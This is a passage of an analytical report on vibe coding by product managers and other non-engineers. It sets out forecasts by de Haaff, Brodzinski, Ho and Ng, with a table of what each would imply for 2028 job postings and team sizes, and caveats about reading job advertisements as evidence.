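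The abilities that last longest are therefore the least specific to vibe coding. Product managers had to choose problems and describe them clearly long before they could build software themselves, and experienced operations staff could already tell when a number looked wrong. If models keep taking over the other parts of the work, employers may stop treating vibe coding as a separate skill and rely more on these older ones.

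### Forecasts, and what they would mean by 2028

In January, Brian de Haaff, who runs the product management software company Aha!, predicted that product managers would be "the new builders" (de Haaff, 2026, *The new era of PM coding is not about vibes*). He expected them to start with internal tools that engineers never prioritize, such as a product catalogue for the sales team, and he thinks people in marketing, sales, support and operations can do the same. He also predicted that the share of code written by AI would grow fivefold every year, which can't continue for long, since a share of 20% would reach 100% in one year.

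Brodzinski took the opposite view in September because he had found no vibe-coded products with lasting success. Lovable passed $500 million in annual sales, which he admits he would have bet against, so he doesn't doubt that people want the tool. He suspects that most of them use it for prototypes.

Ho's forecast is consistent with the skill fading away. After the agents failed his three research tasks in February, he predicted that they would succeed by the end of the decade. Agents that could do those tasks alone would presumably also need much less guidance to build an approval form.

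None of these forecasts gives figures for job advertisements or team size in 2028. The table shows roughly what each would imply, starting from the 5.8% of product manager postings that mentioned prototyping in May 2026. The thresholds are only suggestions.

| If this person is right | Advertisements for product managers in 2028 | Product teams in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| de Haaff | A quarter or more ask for experience of building with AI, often for internal tools | About as many engineers as now, working on products that bring in money while their colleagues build internal tools |
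| Brodzinski | Perhaps 10–20% mention prototyping, but very few expect product managers to build production software | Little change in size, with engineers still building what customers pay for |
| Ho | Few mention coding agents, and more ask for judgement and knowledge of the field | Smaller teams, or teams of the same size that produce much more, with the change still under way |

Ng's expectation of more product managers per engineer would show up differently, in postings for product managers growing faster than postings for engineers.

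Job advertisements alone could be misleading, because employers don't mention skills they take for granted. A company advertising for a manager today is unlikely to ask for typing. If few advertisements mention building with AI in 2028, the skill may have stayed rare or become too ordinary to list. Counting the people who do it would help show which. If most companies in 2028 are like epilot, where only about a fifth of the non-engineers who have agents get changes accepted, vibe coding will have stayed uncommon, as low-code tools did. If most non-engineers are doing it and advertisements still don't mention it, it will have become more like typing.
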